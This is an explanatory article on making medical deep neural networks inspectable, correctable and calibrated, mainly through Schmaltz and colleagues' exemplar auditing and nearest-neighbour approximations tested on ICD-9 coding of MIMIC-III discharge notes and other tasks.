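# Adding introspection, updatability and uncertainty estimates to deep neural networks in medicine

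## The three properties and why medicine asks for them

A deep neural network learns from many labelled examples to turn an input, such as a scan or a clinical note, into a prediction, such as a diagnosis. These networks can classify medical data well, but they usually give the user only a label and a score. Researchers have tried to add three properties to them after training. Introspection lets a user compare a prediction with training cases that have known labels. Updatability lets a user change the network's predictions without retraining it from scratch. Uncertainty estimation gives an estimate of how likely each prediction is to be right.

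One case shows what is missing without these three properties. For many years, American hospitals assigned each patient's stay codes from ICD-9, the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, mainly for billing. In *Exemplar Auditing for Multi-Label Biomedical Text Classification*, Schmaltz and Beam (2020) trained a network at Harvard to assign these codes from discharge notes, using de-identified records from a Boston-area hospital. One test note describes a man with bleeding between the brain and the skull, whose history lists "htn", shorthand for hypertension. The network correctly gave the note code 401.9, unspecified essential hypertension.

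Someone who saw only the code and its score would not know which previously coded patients support the code. If it had been wrong, they could not have corrected the network the same day so that it coded the next similar note correctly. They also could not say how often an answer like this one is right. Roughly three in four of the codes the network assigned to the test notes matched those of the hospital's coders, but that is an average over easy and hard codes, and a code from a note that plainly lists "htn" presumably deserves more confidence than one from a vague note.

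### What would count as having each property

Schmaltz and Beam use "introspection" to mean searching the training set, where the true labels are known, for patients similar to the one at hand. For the hypertension note, their method retrieved a training note with the same shorthand in its history, and the coders had also given that patient 401.9. A plain word search could also have found a note containing "htn", so retrieving a similar note is not enough. The two notes should lie close together in the numbers from which the network computes its prediction, since otherwise the match is evidence about the text but not about the network. The user should see the true label of the retrieved case even when it contradicts the prediction. Good matches should also occur more often with right predictions than with wrong ones, which researchers can check on patients outside the training set.

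Recent work on language models uses "introspection" in a different sense. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) defines it as a model's ability to access its own internal states and report them accurately. It finds that this ability emerges reliably at two to three billion parameters, while one-billion-parameter models perform at or below chance. *Looking Inward* (2024) suggests that such self-knowledge could be extended to let a model assess its chances of success at a complex task. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025), "introspective uncertainty quantification" means prompting the model a second time to review its earlier reasoning and then state its confidence. Two of the three versions also instruct the model to look for flaws in that reasoning.

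All of these rely on what a model produces about itself, and *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* warns that reports detached from the internal states would give false assurance. A retrieved patient, by contrast, is a real case that a person labelled and a clinician can read, and the network does not need to be able to produce language. However, the retrieved patient may be a poor comparison, or the label may be wrong.

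Mistaken or disputed labels are one reason to want updatability. On the note of a woman admitted after an overdose, Schmaltz and Beam's network picked out the word "intubation" and assigned 96.04, the code for inserting a breathing tube. The hospital's coders had recorded 96.71, a code for mechanical ventilation, but not 96.04. It is not obvious who was right, and Schmaltz and Beam say that a non-specialist cannot always tell whether such a mismatch comes from a quirk of ICD-9 coding or from noise in the labels. A hospital might still want its own convention followed. The network is updatable if someone can add or relabel a few stored cases, or adjust a few parameters, so that similar notes receive the preferred code without changing the codes on unrelated notes. Some codes are missing from the training data altogether. In the full set of 8,921 codes, 172 of those on the test notes never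 occur in the training notes, so the network has no examples of them to learn from, and confidence in the network does not help with them.

A model can express uncertainty as a probability. Its probabilities are calibrated if they match how often it is right, so that nine in ten predictions given 90% are correct. A method may instead return a prediction set, a list of possible labels that contains the true one at a stated rate, or decline to answer. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, argue that medical machine learning often neglects uncertainty for individual predictions, although such estimates could support more principled decisions and allow a model to abstain. Calibration over a whole hospital doesn't ensure that individual estimates are reliable, because a network can be overconfident about rare diseases and underconfident about common ones, with the two errors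 cancelling in the total.

### From a note to a prediction

A network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes a new list to the next layer. Schmaltz and Beam's coding network for the fifty most common codes, a fairly small example, first replaces every word with 100 numbers. Then 3,100 filters, each a small set of weights covering one to five adjacent words, slide along the text. For each filter, the network keeps only the strongest response anywhere in the note, a step called max-pooling, and counts a negative response as zero.

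The network turns a note of up to 2,500 words into a vector of 3,100 numbers, and its final layer converts that vector into one score per code. Two notes with almost the same vector receive almost the same scores, even if their wording is very different, so comparing patients' vectors shows similarities that matter to the prediction. A vector stored for such comparisons is called an exemplar vector, and it can represent a whole case or a single word in it.

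Where exactly one of several classes applies, the last step is usually the softmax, which turns the scores z into shares that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{\exp(z_c)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9%. Tripling every score keeps the classes in the same order but raises the top share to 95%. The formula does not tie either figure to how often the network is right. The shares also add up to one for any input, including a scan of an organ that never appeared in training. A discharge note can carry several codes at once, so the coding network applies the sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), to each code's score separately and assigns the code when the result exceeds 0.5. The sigmoid does not tie its results to how often the network is right either.

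The course text *Introduction to Neural Networks* divides training, the process that sets the weights, into four steps: run a case through the network, measure the error against the true label with a loss function, compute how the loss depends on each weight, and adjust each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The coding network has about 1.5 million weights in its filters and final layer, and all the codes share the filters. Ordinary training is therefore poorly suited to fixing a single code, because it can disturb the others.

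Performance on the training cases is also a bad guide to performance on new ones, because a deep network has enough weights to reproduce its training labels perfectly even when they were assigned at random. According to a University of Oslo lecture (2021), longer training usually makes estimates from the training data more over-optimistic, because the network overfits, meaning it picks up relations that do not hold for new data. Researchers therefore keep some cases out of training. For the fifty most common codes, Schmaltz and Beam trained on 8,066 notes, chose their settings on another 1,573 and tested on a further 1,729. Uncertainty methods often need one more reserved group, the calibration set, to turn scores into probabilities or prediction sets. Overfitting also affects introspection. If the network classified a retrieved training case correctly, that is weaker evidence than it looks,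 because the network could learn from that case's label.

An ICD-9 code is a coarse label because it applies to a whole note, even though perhaps only three words in the note bear on it. A fine label would mark those words. Schmaltz and Beam observe that coarse labels such as billing codes are often the only ones readily available in healthcare, while investigators want to ask questions at a finer level. Their test notes had an average of six of the fifty most common codes each, so knowing that two whole notes are similar is of limited use to a coder, who needs to know whether the similarity is in the hypertension or the head injury.

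Holding cases back guards against overfitting only if future patients resemble past ones. Distribution shift is a difference between the patients or data used to build a model and those it is later used on. Slides by Buettner illustrate it with two skin lesions, both melanomas. The network correctly labelled the one from Barcelona but labelled the one from Sydney a nevus, a common mole that is usually harmless. It gave both answers with 99% confidence. A clinician relying on that score could not have told the right answer from the wrong one, and the error would have sent a cancer patient home.

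### Why weights and heat maps leave the first question open

Medical researchers can already look inside a prediction model by reading its coefficients. In a logistic regression, a coefficient of 0.5 on smoking means that smoking multiplies the odds of the outcome by exp(0.5), or about 1.65, if the other variables stay the same. This interpretation requires a single best set of coefficients for the data, which normally exists if no predictor is a combination of the others.

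A deep network has no such set. In the coding network, doubling all the weights of one filter and halving the weights that connect it to the final layer leaves every prediction unchanged. So does exchanging two filters of the same width, along with their connections. The final layer also holds two weights for each pairing of a filter with a code, one counting for the code and one against it, and only the difference between them affects the score. Adding 5 to both changes no patient's prediction, yet it could turn a negative weight "for" hypertension into a positive one. Beyond these exact equivalences, two training runs from different random starting points tend to end in weights that differ less systematically and predict about equally well.

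Statisticians call such parameters unidentifiable, meaning that even unlimited data would not single out one true value for each. Schmaltz (2019), in *Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels*, concludes that explaining a network by post-hoc methods, those applied after training, has difficulties with no ready solution. He calls his own method unsuitable for explaining a model in the formal sense, though possibly useful for analysing the model and its data. A clinician who takes a retrieved training case for the cause of a prediction is reading too much into it, because the case only shows what the network treats as similar.

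Heat maps, the more familiar answer, colour the pixels of a scan or the words of a note by their weight in the prediction. For text, they often use attention, a mechanism in many networks that gives some words more influence than others. Schmaltz and Beam object that attention and related methods provide no clear way to judge how far a new case reflects the training data. A map of the hypertension note might highlight "htn", showing the reader where to look, but it would not show whether any earlier patients had that shorthand in their notes or, if they did, whether they had the diagnosis.

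The same note shows how little a highlighted word can explain on its own. The network also assigned the code for raised cholesterol, which was correct, and gave its highest score to the word "high", just before "cholesterol". A reader who saw only the highlight might suspect that "high" before any word would trigger the code. The matched training note has "hypercholesteremia" at the corresponding point, which makes this less likely, though a single match can hardly rule it out.

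### Where the programme came from

The work began with grammar, when Schmaltz was finishing a doctorate in computer science at Harvard with a 2019 dissertation on ordering and correcting text. *Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels*, which he first posted that year, starts from the related problem of how a network that has learned only whether a sentence contains an error can mark the wrong words. Schmaltz traced the sentence's score back to the individual words. The same step yields a vector for each word, which one can compare with the vectors of words in the training set. He called this comparison exemplar auditing.

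The comparison uses a database that users can add to. Schmaltz found that, in some settings, the database could help reduce false alarms on correct sentences of a kind unlike the training text, without changing the network's weights. So although a mistake in this task meant only a misplaced red underline, introspection and a limited form of updatability were present from the start.

Schmaltz began applying this work to medicine in 2020, with Beam. Their April paper on discharge notes extended exemplar auditing from a yes-or-no label to many labels at once. In August, *The Spine Journal* published their four-page guide, *Sharpening the Resolution on Data Matters* (Schmaltz and Beam, 2020). The guide begins by noting that statistics had long been the main tool for analysing clinical trials and building prediction models, and that the growth of healthcare data and computing power was now giving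 machine learning an ever larger role. The April paper is also about resolution, by which it means the gap between labels for whole documents and questions about particular features inside them. It presents its method as a way of understanding models and data that differs from interpreting coefficients or examining p-values. The user reads a few local features, the predictions and known labels that go with them, and the distances to the nearest labelled training cases.

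Schmaltz and Rasooly (2022) name all three properties in the title of *Introspection, Updatability, and Uncertainty Quantification with Transformers*, a paper for a machine learning safety workshop at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. They call for all three whenever someone deploys a Transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They report that all three can be achieved by approximating the network with a simpler model that predicts from the distances between a new case and stored, labelled cases. People can then inspect and change the stored cases, and an accompanying method uses the same approximation to build prediction sets. They tested the approach on the kind of task Schmaltz had used for grammar, which is to find features inside a text with labels only for the whole text. They deliberately chose hard conditions, with low accuracy, uneven classes and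 shifted data.

According to his own publication list, Schmaltz is now the founder of the company Reexpress AI, and his 2025 papers build similarity to training cases and distance from them into the function that produces a network's output probabilities.

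## Expressing a prediction through labelled training cases

Showing a clinician a similar patient from the training set explains little if the prediction does not depend on that patient. In *Approximate Conditional Coverage & Calibration via Neural Model Approximations*, Schmaltz and Rasooly (2022) make the prediction depend directly on such cases. Their nearest-neighbour approximation replaces the network's output with a short formula that sums contributions from the K nearest labelled cases. They fit this formula to give nearly the same answers as the network. Schmaltz had used the approximation for yes-or-no questions in the 2021 journal version of his grammar paper, and the 2022 version extends it to any number of classes.

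### From a trained network to a set of stored cases

The procedure starts with an already trained network. For the grammar task, Schmaltz used BERT-large, a language model with 340 million weights trained on 3.3 billion words of unlabelled text. He froze the weights so that no later step changed them. For each word in a sentence, the frozen network produces numbers that depend on the whole sentence, so "cold" gets different numbers in "a cold room" and in "she has a cold".

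Schmaltz added a small convolutional layer on top of the frozen network, which Schmaltz and Rasooly call the memory layer. For each word, it takes 4,396 numbers, most of them from the top four layers of BERT, and computes 1,000 weighted sums of them, using the same weights for every word. Each sum covers a single word because BERT's numbers already reflect the context. Max-pooling and a final linear layer then turn these sums into a score for each class, as in the coding network. These additions, including a table of word vectors, have about 6.6 million weights, or 2% of BERT's total. Schmaltz trained them on true labels.

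The 1,000 weighted sums for a word are its exemplar vector. Schmaltz prefers "exemplar" to "prototype" because each vector belongs to one actual case rather than being a class average.

Max-pooling also lets Schmaltz trace a sentence's score back to its words, because each filter's contribution comes from the single word with the highest response. He adds up each word's contributions separately for and against the presence of an error, and includes the constant term for each class. The difference between the two totals is the word's score, and a positive score marks the word as an error.

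The next step is to run the labelled training cases through the frozen network and the memory layer and store the results as the support set. Each entry holds an exemplar vector, a reference to the text it came from, the memory layer's prediction and the true label. If only whole documents have labels, each word's entry has its document's label.

An entry can represent a word or a whole case, depending on the task. Schmaltz and Rasooly classified each amino acid in a protein as part of a helix, a strand or neither, so they stored one vector per amino acid. They classified whole film reviews as positive or negative, so they stored one vector of 2,000 numbers per review. Half of these numbers were the maxima over the whole text, and the other half came from the word that contributed most to the predicted class.

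Schmaltz and Beam matched positions in the text of the discharge notes. For the code marking long-term anticoagulant use, the nearest position in the training notes was the word "on", in a list that included "a fib on coumadin". Coumadin is an anticoagulant, and "a fib" is atrial fibrillation, a common reason for taking one. "On" means little by itself, so the match makes sense only because the vector also covers neighbouring words.

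Schmaltz and Rasooly updated the protein base network in one pass through the data and the memory layer in the next, for up to 16 passes. We therefore can't tell from the protein results how well a memory layer would have worked on a network that hadn't been adjusted to fit it.

### The formula

For a new case, the method computes the exemplar vector and finds the K stored vectors at the smallest Euclidean distance from it. The score for class c is then

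$$f^c(x)^{\text{KNN}} = \beta^c + \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \left(\tanh(f^c(x_k)) + \gamma^c\, y_k^c\right), \qquad w_k = \frac{\exp(-d_k/\eta)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(-d_j/\eta)}$$

Here d<sub>k</sub> is the distance to neighbour k, and f<sup>c</sup>(x<sub>k</sub>) is the memory layer's output for that neighbour. The label y is +1 if the neighbour truly belongs to class c and −1 if not. The weights w are a softmax over the negative distances, so nearer neighbours get larger weights.

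The tanh function limits the memory layer's output to between −1 and 1. Without it, one neighbour with an extreme output could outweigh everything else. In one of Schmaltz's grammar networks, a quarter of the words flagged in a test set had raw scores above 16, so large that a label of +1 or −1 would hardly have mattered.

The remaining symbols are the parameters to learn. For each class, β shifts the score up or down, and γ sets how much a neighbour's true label counts relative to the network's output for that neighbour. The temperature η, which all classes share, sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. With C classes there are 2C + 1 parameters, or seven for the three protein classes. Schmaltz and Rasooly set K to 25 in all their experiments.

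A small example with K = 3 shows the arithmetic. The question is yes-or-no, so one score is enough, and a score above zero means yes. The temperature is 1, β is 0 and γ is 1.

| Distance | Weight | Network's output after tanh | True label | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.9 | +1 | 0.665 × 1.9 = 1.264 |
| 2 | 0.245 | 0.6 | −1 | 0.245 × (−0.4) = −0.098 |
| 3 | 0.090 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.090 × (−1.5) = −0.135 |

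The contributions sum to about 1.03, so the prediction is positive. A majority vote would have been negative, since two of the three neighbours have negative labels. The nearest case determines the result because it has two thirds of the weight and its output and label agree. The network misclassified the case at distance 2, so that case's output and label largely cancel. Relabelling the nearest case as negative would lower the sum to about −0.30 and make the prediction negative.

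The score depends a good deal on the temperature. Raising the temperature from 1 to 10 would change the three weights to 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30 and lower the score to 0.11, barely above zero.

The weights depend only on the differences between the distances. Neighbours at distances of 101, 102 and 103 would receive the same weights as neighbours at 1, 2 and 3, and the score would again be 1.03. A patient unlike anyone in the support set can therefore get as high a score as a patient with close matches. For this reason, Schmaltz treats the raw distance to the nearest match as a separate sign of reliability.

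### Fitting the formula to the network

One could choose the parameters so that the formula predicts the true labels as well as possible. That would give an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier, perhaps a good one, but it would have no particular claim to behave like the network. Schmaltz and Rasooly fit the formula to the memory layer's outputs instead. With o for the memory layer's output for a class, a for the formula's and σ for the sigmoid, they minimise

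$$L = -\sigma(o)\log\sigma(a) - (1-\sigma(o))\log(1-\sigma(a))$$

averaged over the classes. If σ(o) is 0.8 for some case, the loss is lowest when σ(a) is also 0.8, even if the true answer is no. True labels still affect the result, but only as the labels of the neighbours.

The cases for this step have to come from outside the support set, because a stored case would be its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero. Schmaltz and Rasooly used a random tenth of each task's validation data. They adjusted the parameters on half of it and used the other half to pick the training pass that left the fewest disagreements between the formula and the memory layer. Whenever a pass brought no improvement, they computed the loss only on the cases where the two still disagreed, until they reached a new minimum. This avoids fitting the exact size of extreme outputs.

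A formula with so few parameters needs little data. In one of the 2021 experiments, Schmaltz fitted it on half of 245 film reviews, although each review provides many examples because it contains many words.

### How closely the formula follows the network

Schmaltz and Rasooly compared the formula's performance with the memory layer's on each task. For grammar, they used F0.5, a score that combines precision (the share of flagged words that are errors) and recall (the share of errors that the model flags), giving precision more weight.

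| Test data | Measure | Memory layer | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins, TS115 set (29,704 amino acids) | Accuracy | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Proteins, CASP12 set (7,256 amino acids) | Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Film reviews (488) | Accuracy | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Twitter messages, after training on film reviews (about 4,750) | Accuracy | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Learners' essays with news text added (about 93,000 words) | F0.5 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

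The formula loses no accuracy on any of these test sets, including the two with a distribution shift, but it may still give different answers from the memory layer. Two models that are each right on 77% of cases could disagree on as many as 46% of them if they never made a mistake on the same case. Where the formula is more accurate than the memory layer, as on the shifted grammar data, the two must have disagreed on some cases.

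In the 2021 paper, the distance-weighted formula with K = 8 gave the same answer as the network for 94.3%, 96.5% and 97.0% of 14,867 words from 972 held-out sentences, depending on how Schmaltz had trained the network. Agreement was lowest for a network trained only on sentence labels and highest for one that also learned from labels on individual words.

These percentages are less impressive than they look, because most words are not errors and both models leave them unflagged. Judging by the precision and recall that Schmaltz reports for the test set, the three networks flagged roughly 12%, 8% and 6% of its words. A model that never flagged anything would therefore have agreed with them on about 88%, 92% and 94% of words. When Schmaltz scored the formula as if the network's flags were the correct labels, its F0.5 was about 76 out of 100 in all three cases. The agreement figures are also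 probably a little high, since he used the same kind of count on held-out data to choose K and to decide when to stop fitting.

Models with similar overall scores can also differ in their balance of false alarms and missed errors. On the essays with added news text, one of the 2021 networks flagged 7,327 words and its approximation flagged 5,837. The approximation's F0.5 was slightly higher, 27 against 26, because a larger share of its flags were correct, but it found about 235 fewer real errors. A hospital screening for a dangerous condition might not want to miss more cases in exchange for fewer false alarms, and it could not detect this difference from the F0.5 alone.

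Schmaltz found that the formula and the network are more likely to disagree on words that at least one of them gets wrong. Schmaltz and Rasooly report the same pattern, in which disagreements tend to occur where the network is unreliable. A disagreement is therefore a useful warning sign, but the approximation is also least faithful on the network's mistakes, which are often the predictions that someone investigating a failure most wants to understand.

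Schmaltz describes the goal of this work as reliable deployment in medical applications, but the evidence on fidelity so far comes from learners' English, film reviews, Twitter messages and proteins. Neither paper fitted the formula to a network that processes patient records, and the agreement might not be as high there, for example on rare diagnoses with few stored cases.

### Choosing K, the weights and the layer

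For the 2021 paper, Schmaltz tried K values of 1, 3, 5, 8 and 25. He chose 8 because a person has to read the neighbours, and 25 was only marginally better for some of the networks. With only the nearest neighbour (K = 1), agreement ranged from 92.8% to 96.5%, half a percentage point to one and a half points lower than with K = 8.

Schmaltz also tried giving all eight neighbours equal weight, and learning a fixed weight for each rank. Agreement under all three schemes was within a fifth of a point, so the neighbours' relative distances barely mattered on these data. He kept the distance weights mainly to help readers, who would have to take the eighth neighbour as seriously as the first if the weights were equal. The rank weights also added parameters and were sensitive to their starting values.

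Schmaltz and Rasooly take their vectors from one place, near the end of the network. In an important forerunner, *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) find the 75 nearest training cases at every layer and use only those cases' labels. For each class, they count the neighbours, across all layers, that belong to other classes. They compare this count with the counts for a calibration set and predict the class with the best support, without fitting a formula to the network's output.

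Papernot and McDaniel search every layer because, if a network misclassifies an input, the numbers representing that input must have moved closer to those of the wrong class at some layer, and the neighbours' labels can reveal where. In their tests on images, the method's accuracy was close to the network's, at 99.1% against 99.2% for handwritten digits, 90.9% against 90.6% for house numbers and 93.6% against 93.4% for traffic signs. They credit the idea of explaining by example to Caruana and colleagues, who had suggested comparing cases by the numbers inside a network with a single layer.

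To explain a single prediction, Papernot and McDaniel showed the reader ten neighbours, all from the last hidden layer.

Seventy-five neighbours at each of several layers would be too many to read. The last layer also has a drawback, because the network has by then discarded much of the information irrelevant to the label. Two patients can be close in that layer and still differ in ways that matter to a clinician, such as age or kidney function.

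### Search cost, patient records and closed networks

Storage and computation depend largely on whether the system keeps one vector per case or one per word. A vector of 1,000 numbers takes about 4 kilobytes. For the 8,066 training notes in the fifty-code task, one vector per note would need about 32 megabytes. One per word, at up to 2,500 words a note, could need 80 gigabytes, and comparing every word of a long new note with all of them would mean computing about 50 billion distances. A hospital could reduce that number by searching only for the words that led to a predicted code.

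Schmaltz used exact search, which compares a new vector with every stored one, and found it reasonably fast on graphics processors at the scale of his experiments. Papernot and McDaniel used locality-sensitive hashing because the early layers of their networks produced tens of thousands of numbers per image. This method sorts vectors into groups so that similar ones tend to land together, then searches only the groups that match the new case. It is faster but can miss the true nearest neighbour, which can change the prediction when the neighbours determine it. Schmaltz avoided approximate search in his experiments to exclude this source of variation.

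A hospital can share an ordinary network as a file of weights, but the approximation cannot run without its support set, and users cannot inspect the neighbours without access to the underlying notes or scans. Removing these records would not change the predictions, but it would remove most of the reason for using the approximation. The remaining vectors also come from patient data and may not be anonymous. Deleting a patient's entries from the support set prevents them from being used as neighbours, but the network's weights still reflect any training on that patient's record.

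Schmaltz notes that the support set can overlap with the training set only partly or not at all. A hospital could in principle take a network trained elsewhere and fill the support set with its own patients' cases, without the records leaving the hospital. It would still have to check how closely the formula matches the network's predictions using those cases.

All of this requires access to the network's internal numbers. Many commercial models are available only through a service that returns text and perhaps some scores. One could compute the vectors with a different, open network and fit the formula to the closed model's answers, but the distances would then measure similarity in the open network. Even if the formula's answers closely matched the closed model's, this would not show that the closed model relies on the same similarities.

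### Does explaining the approximation explain the network?

One objection is that the neighbours explain the formula rather than the network. When the two give different predictions, the formula accounts for a prediction the network never made, and even when their predictions match, they may compute them differently.

Schmaltz and Rasooly deploy the approximation, which they describe as "the model we use in practice", in place of the Transformer's own output. The neighbours, their weights and their labels then give the score exactly, and a user can check the sum by hand. Agreement with the original network is still a reason to expect similar performance, but it is no longer required for the explanation to be true.

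This answers the objection only for the last step of the computation. A network with hundreds of millions of weights still produces the distances and the outputs that the formula takes from each neighbour. A clinician can see that one earlier patient contributed most of the score and can judge whether the comparison is fair, but the formula does not show which features of the two notes made their vectors close.

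The approximation is also a different model, so a hospital that has tested the original network cannot assume that its test results still hold. Even if only a few per cent of answers change, the changes could all fall on one diagnosis. Schmaltz tested a more cautious option that keeps the original network and filters its flags. It accepts a flagged word only if the network also flagged the nearest stored word and that word came from a sentence with an error. For the network trained on sentence labels, this raised precision from 48% to 57% but lowered recall from 37% to 27%. With this option, the stored case only checks the prediction and does not account for its score.

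## Inspecting a prediction against its nearest labelled cases

The nearest-neighbour formula combines many stored cases into one score. In their study of discharge notes, Schmaltz and Beam kept the network's own prediction and gave the reader up to four labelled training notes to compare it with. Because a note usually has several codes, the method first finds the words that led the network to assign each one.

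### Tracing a code to its words

As in the grammar network, the method traces each filter's strongest response back to its source, here a run of one to five words. Schmaltz and Beam multiply the response by the filter's weight for the code and credit the product to every word in the run. The score of word n for code c is

$$s_n^c = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \left(W_{c,m}^{+} - W_{c,m}^{-}\right) g_m\, [\,n \in R_m\,] + b_c^{+} - b_c^{-}$$

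Here g<sub>m</sub> is the strongest response of filter m and R<sub>m</sub> is the run of words that produced it. The square bracket equals 1 if word n is in that run and 0 otherwise. W<sup>+</sup> and W<sup>−</sup> are the filter's weights for and against the code, and the two b terms are constants.

Suppose a note reads only "history htn high cholesterol" and the network has three filters. For the hypertension code, they might give:

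| Filter | Words with the strongest response | Response | Net weight | Credit to each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | htn | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| B | history htn high | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | cholesterol | 1.0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

If the constants add up to −1, "htn" scores 2.5, "history" and "high" score −0.5 each, and "cholesterol" scores −1.4. The score for the whole note is 3.0 + 0.5 − 0.4 − 1.0 = 2.1, but the four word scores add up to only 0.1, because that sum includes filter B three times and the constants four times. The word scores can therefore rank words as evidence for a code, but they can't be read as each word's share of the note's score.

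Ordinary training looks only at the score for the whole note, so it may leave the evidence spread over many words. To concentrate it, Schmaltz and Beam continue training with a min-max loss, which has two parts:

$$L_{\min} = -\log(1-\sigma(s_{\min})), \qquad L_{\max} = -Y\log\sigma(s_{\max}) - (1-Y)\log(1-\sigma(s_{\max}))$$

s<sub>min</sub> and s<sub>max</sub> are the lowest and highest word scores for the code, and Y is 1 if the hospital's coders gave the note that code and 0 if they did not. The first part pushes the lowest score below zero in every note, on the assumption that no code concerns every word. The second part pushes the highest score above zero when the note has the code, and pushes the highest score, and therefore all the scores, below zero when it does not. In the example, the two parts come to 0.22 and 0.08 if the coders gave the code. If they did not, the second part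 rises to 2.58, and training lowers the score of "htn".

Word scores trained in this way may not be comparable between codes, which is a problem for a coder who wants to see the five most likely codes. Schmaltz and Beam therefore use a second copy of the final layer to score the whole note. They add this score to the highest word score, train the sum with a third loss, and assign the code when the sum is above zero.

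Nobody had marked the relevant words in the discharge notes, so Schmaltz and Beam could not measure how often the highlighted words were relevant. Schmaltz could measure this for grammatical errors, which people had marked individually. After training on sentence labels alone, his network with one-word filters on top of BERT reached an F1 (a score that weighs precision and recall equally) of 41 out of 100, compared with 26 for flagging every word. The min-max loss raised precision from 48% to 55% but cut recall from 37% to 29%.

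The results depended heavily on the network's design. With fewer filters, each three to five words wide, precision was only 27%, although the network classified whole sentences just as well. With wide filters and no BERT, F1 was 29, barely better than flagging everything. The discharge-note network also has mostly wide filters and no BERT, which is a reason to treat its highlights as suggestions, even though shorthand such as "htn" is presumably easier to pinpoint than a grammatical error.

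### Retrieving four neighbours

In the fifty-code network, a word's exemplar vector has 6,200 numbers. Half are each filter's average response over the runs of words that include that word. The filters are up to five words wide, so these runs can together cover nine words. The other half are each filter's strongest response in the whole note, so they are the same for every word in the note.

Schmaltz and Beam keep the support set small by storing only the highest-scoring word for each code that the network predicted or the coders assigned. At about six codes per note, this comes to roughly 50,000 vectors, or a little over a gigabyte.

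A single nearest neighbour can mislead because, even if it has the predicted code, a note without the code may be almost as close. For each predicted code, exemplar auditing therefore retrieves the nearest stored case from each of four groups, defined by whether the network predicted the code for that case and whether the coders assigned it.

| Nearest of the four | Network predicted the code | Coders assigned the code | What a reviewer can conclude |
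|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | Yes | Yes | The network was right on similar text, which supports the new prediction |
| False negative | No | Yes | The code may well apply, but the network is inconsistent on such text |
| False positive | Yes | No | The network may be repeating an error, or the coders may have missed the code in the stored note |
| True negative | No | No | Similar text did not receive the code, so someone should check the new note closely |

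The distances show how clear the pattern is. Schmaltz and Beam convert the four distances into shares that add up to one, using a softmax over the negative distances. Four equally distant cases get 0.25 each. If the true positive is one unit closer than the other three, which are equally distant, its share is 0.475. At one and a half units closer, its share is about 0.6. For the hypertension note, the true positive had a share of 0.604 for "htn" but only 0.384 for the word "high" before "cholesterol", so the second match warrants less confidence.

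When the stakes are high, a hospital could reject any predicted code whose nearest labelled case is not a true positive, or send it to a person for review. Schmaltz and Beam see the comparison mainly as a way to organise that review.

### Reading the patterns in real notes

Schmaltz and Beam print examples from three randomly chosen test notes. In one, the patient had received an antibiotic for "an e coli uti", a urinary tract infection, and the network correctly assigned the code for it. The nearest stored case was a false positive with a share of 0.367, ahead of the true positive at 0.304. But the false positive's note also describes an E. coli urinary infection, treated with two antibiotics. The coders probably overlooked it, although a coding rule could also explain the missing code. Adding the code to the stored note's labels would make it a true positive. A rule that accepted a code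 only when the nearest case was a true positive would have rejected this correct prediction.

The same patient took Coumadin, and the network assigned the code for long-term anticoagulant use. Again the nearest case was a false positive, but this time the coders had not given the new note the code either, so the prediction counts as an error in the study. The new note, the false positive and the nearest true positive all mention atrial fibrillation and Coumadin, yet only the true positive has the code. A reviewer who read all three would suspect inconsistent coding but would need to know the hospital's convention to be sure.

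For the woman who had taken an overdose, the network correctly assigned the code for haemodialysis, but the nearest case was a true negative, with a share of 0.381 compared with 0.263 for the true positive. The matched word in the true negative was "ij", which refers to a neck vein used for lines, and the next word was "cvvhd", a continuous form of haemodialysis. The coders had left the haemodialysis code off that note but had assigned it to the nearest false negative, where the matched word was "cvvhd", so one of the two labels may well be wrong.

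A hospital could also search its already coded notes for labelling errors by looking for predictions that disagree with the coders even though the nearest case is a true positive. In the overdose note, the network assigned code 311, for depressive disorders not classified elsewhere, and the nearest case was a true positive that also mentioned depression. The coders had not recorded 311, possibly because the patient had a reported history of bipolar disorder, which has its own codes. The hospital should therefore reread any note found this way before changing its label.

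### Results on MIMIC-III

The notes come from MIMIC-III, a large collection of hospital records that researchers can use under a data agreement. Schmaltz and Beam ran one study with fifty codes, using 8,066 notes for training and 1,729 for testing, and another with all 8,921 codes, using 47,723 notes for training and 3,372 for testing. The notes in the larger test set had 18 codes on average.

The table shows precision and recall for the network alone and for several ways of using the retrieved cases. Both measures are micro-averaged, meaning they pool all code assignments, so common codes affect them most.

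| Rule for keeping a predicted code | 50 codes: precision / recall | All codes: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0.765 / 0.586 | 0.727 / 0.343 |
| Add the nearest case's score, weighted by its share | 0.769 / 0.575 | 0.760 / 0.324 |
| Use only the nearest case's score | 0.777 / 0.548 | 0.777 / 0.294 |
| Nearest case must be a true positive | 0.784 / 0.501 | 0.785 / 0.263 |
| Same, with a share above 0.4 | 0.871 / 0.208 | 0.815 / 0.203 |
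| Same, with a share above 0.6 | 0.984 / 0.018 | 0.885 / 0.071 |

Requiring the nearest case to be a true positive helps only a little, because the type of the nearest case is weakly related to whether a prediction is correct. On the 50 codes, the network alone made roughly 7,900 assignments to the test notes, and the rule removed about 1,300 of them. Two thirds of the removed assignments were correct, compared with 78% of those that remained.

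The relative distance is more informative, but only about 190 codes across 1,729 notes passed the 0.6 threshold. About three of those were wrong. That threshold might suit a hospital that wants to automate a few very safe assignments, but it leaves nearly all the work to the coders. Schmaltz and Beam also tried a threshold of 0.2, which could not change anything because the nearest of four cases always has a share of at least 0.25.

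The results do not compare the distances with the network's own scores for this purpose, so they do not show how much the neighbours add. Assigning a code only when the network's score is well above the usual cut-off should also raise precision and lower recall.

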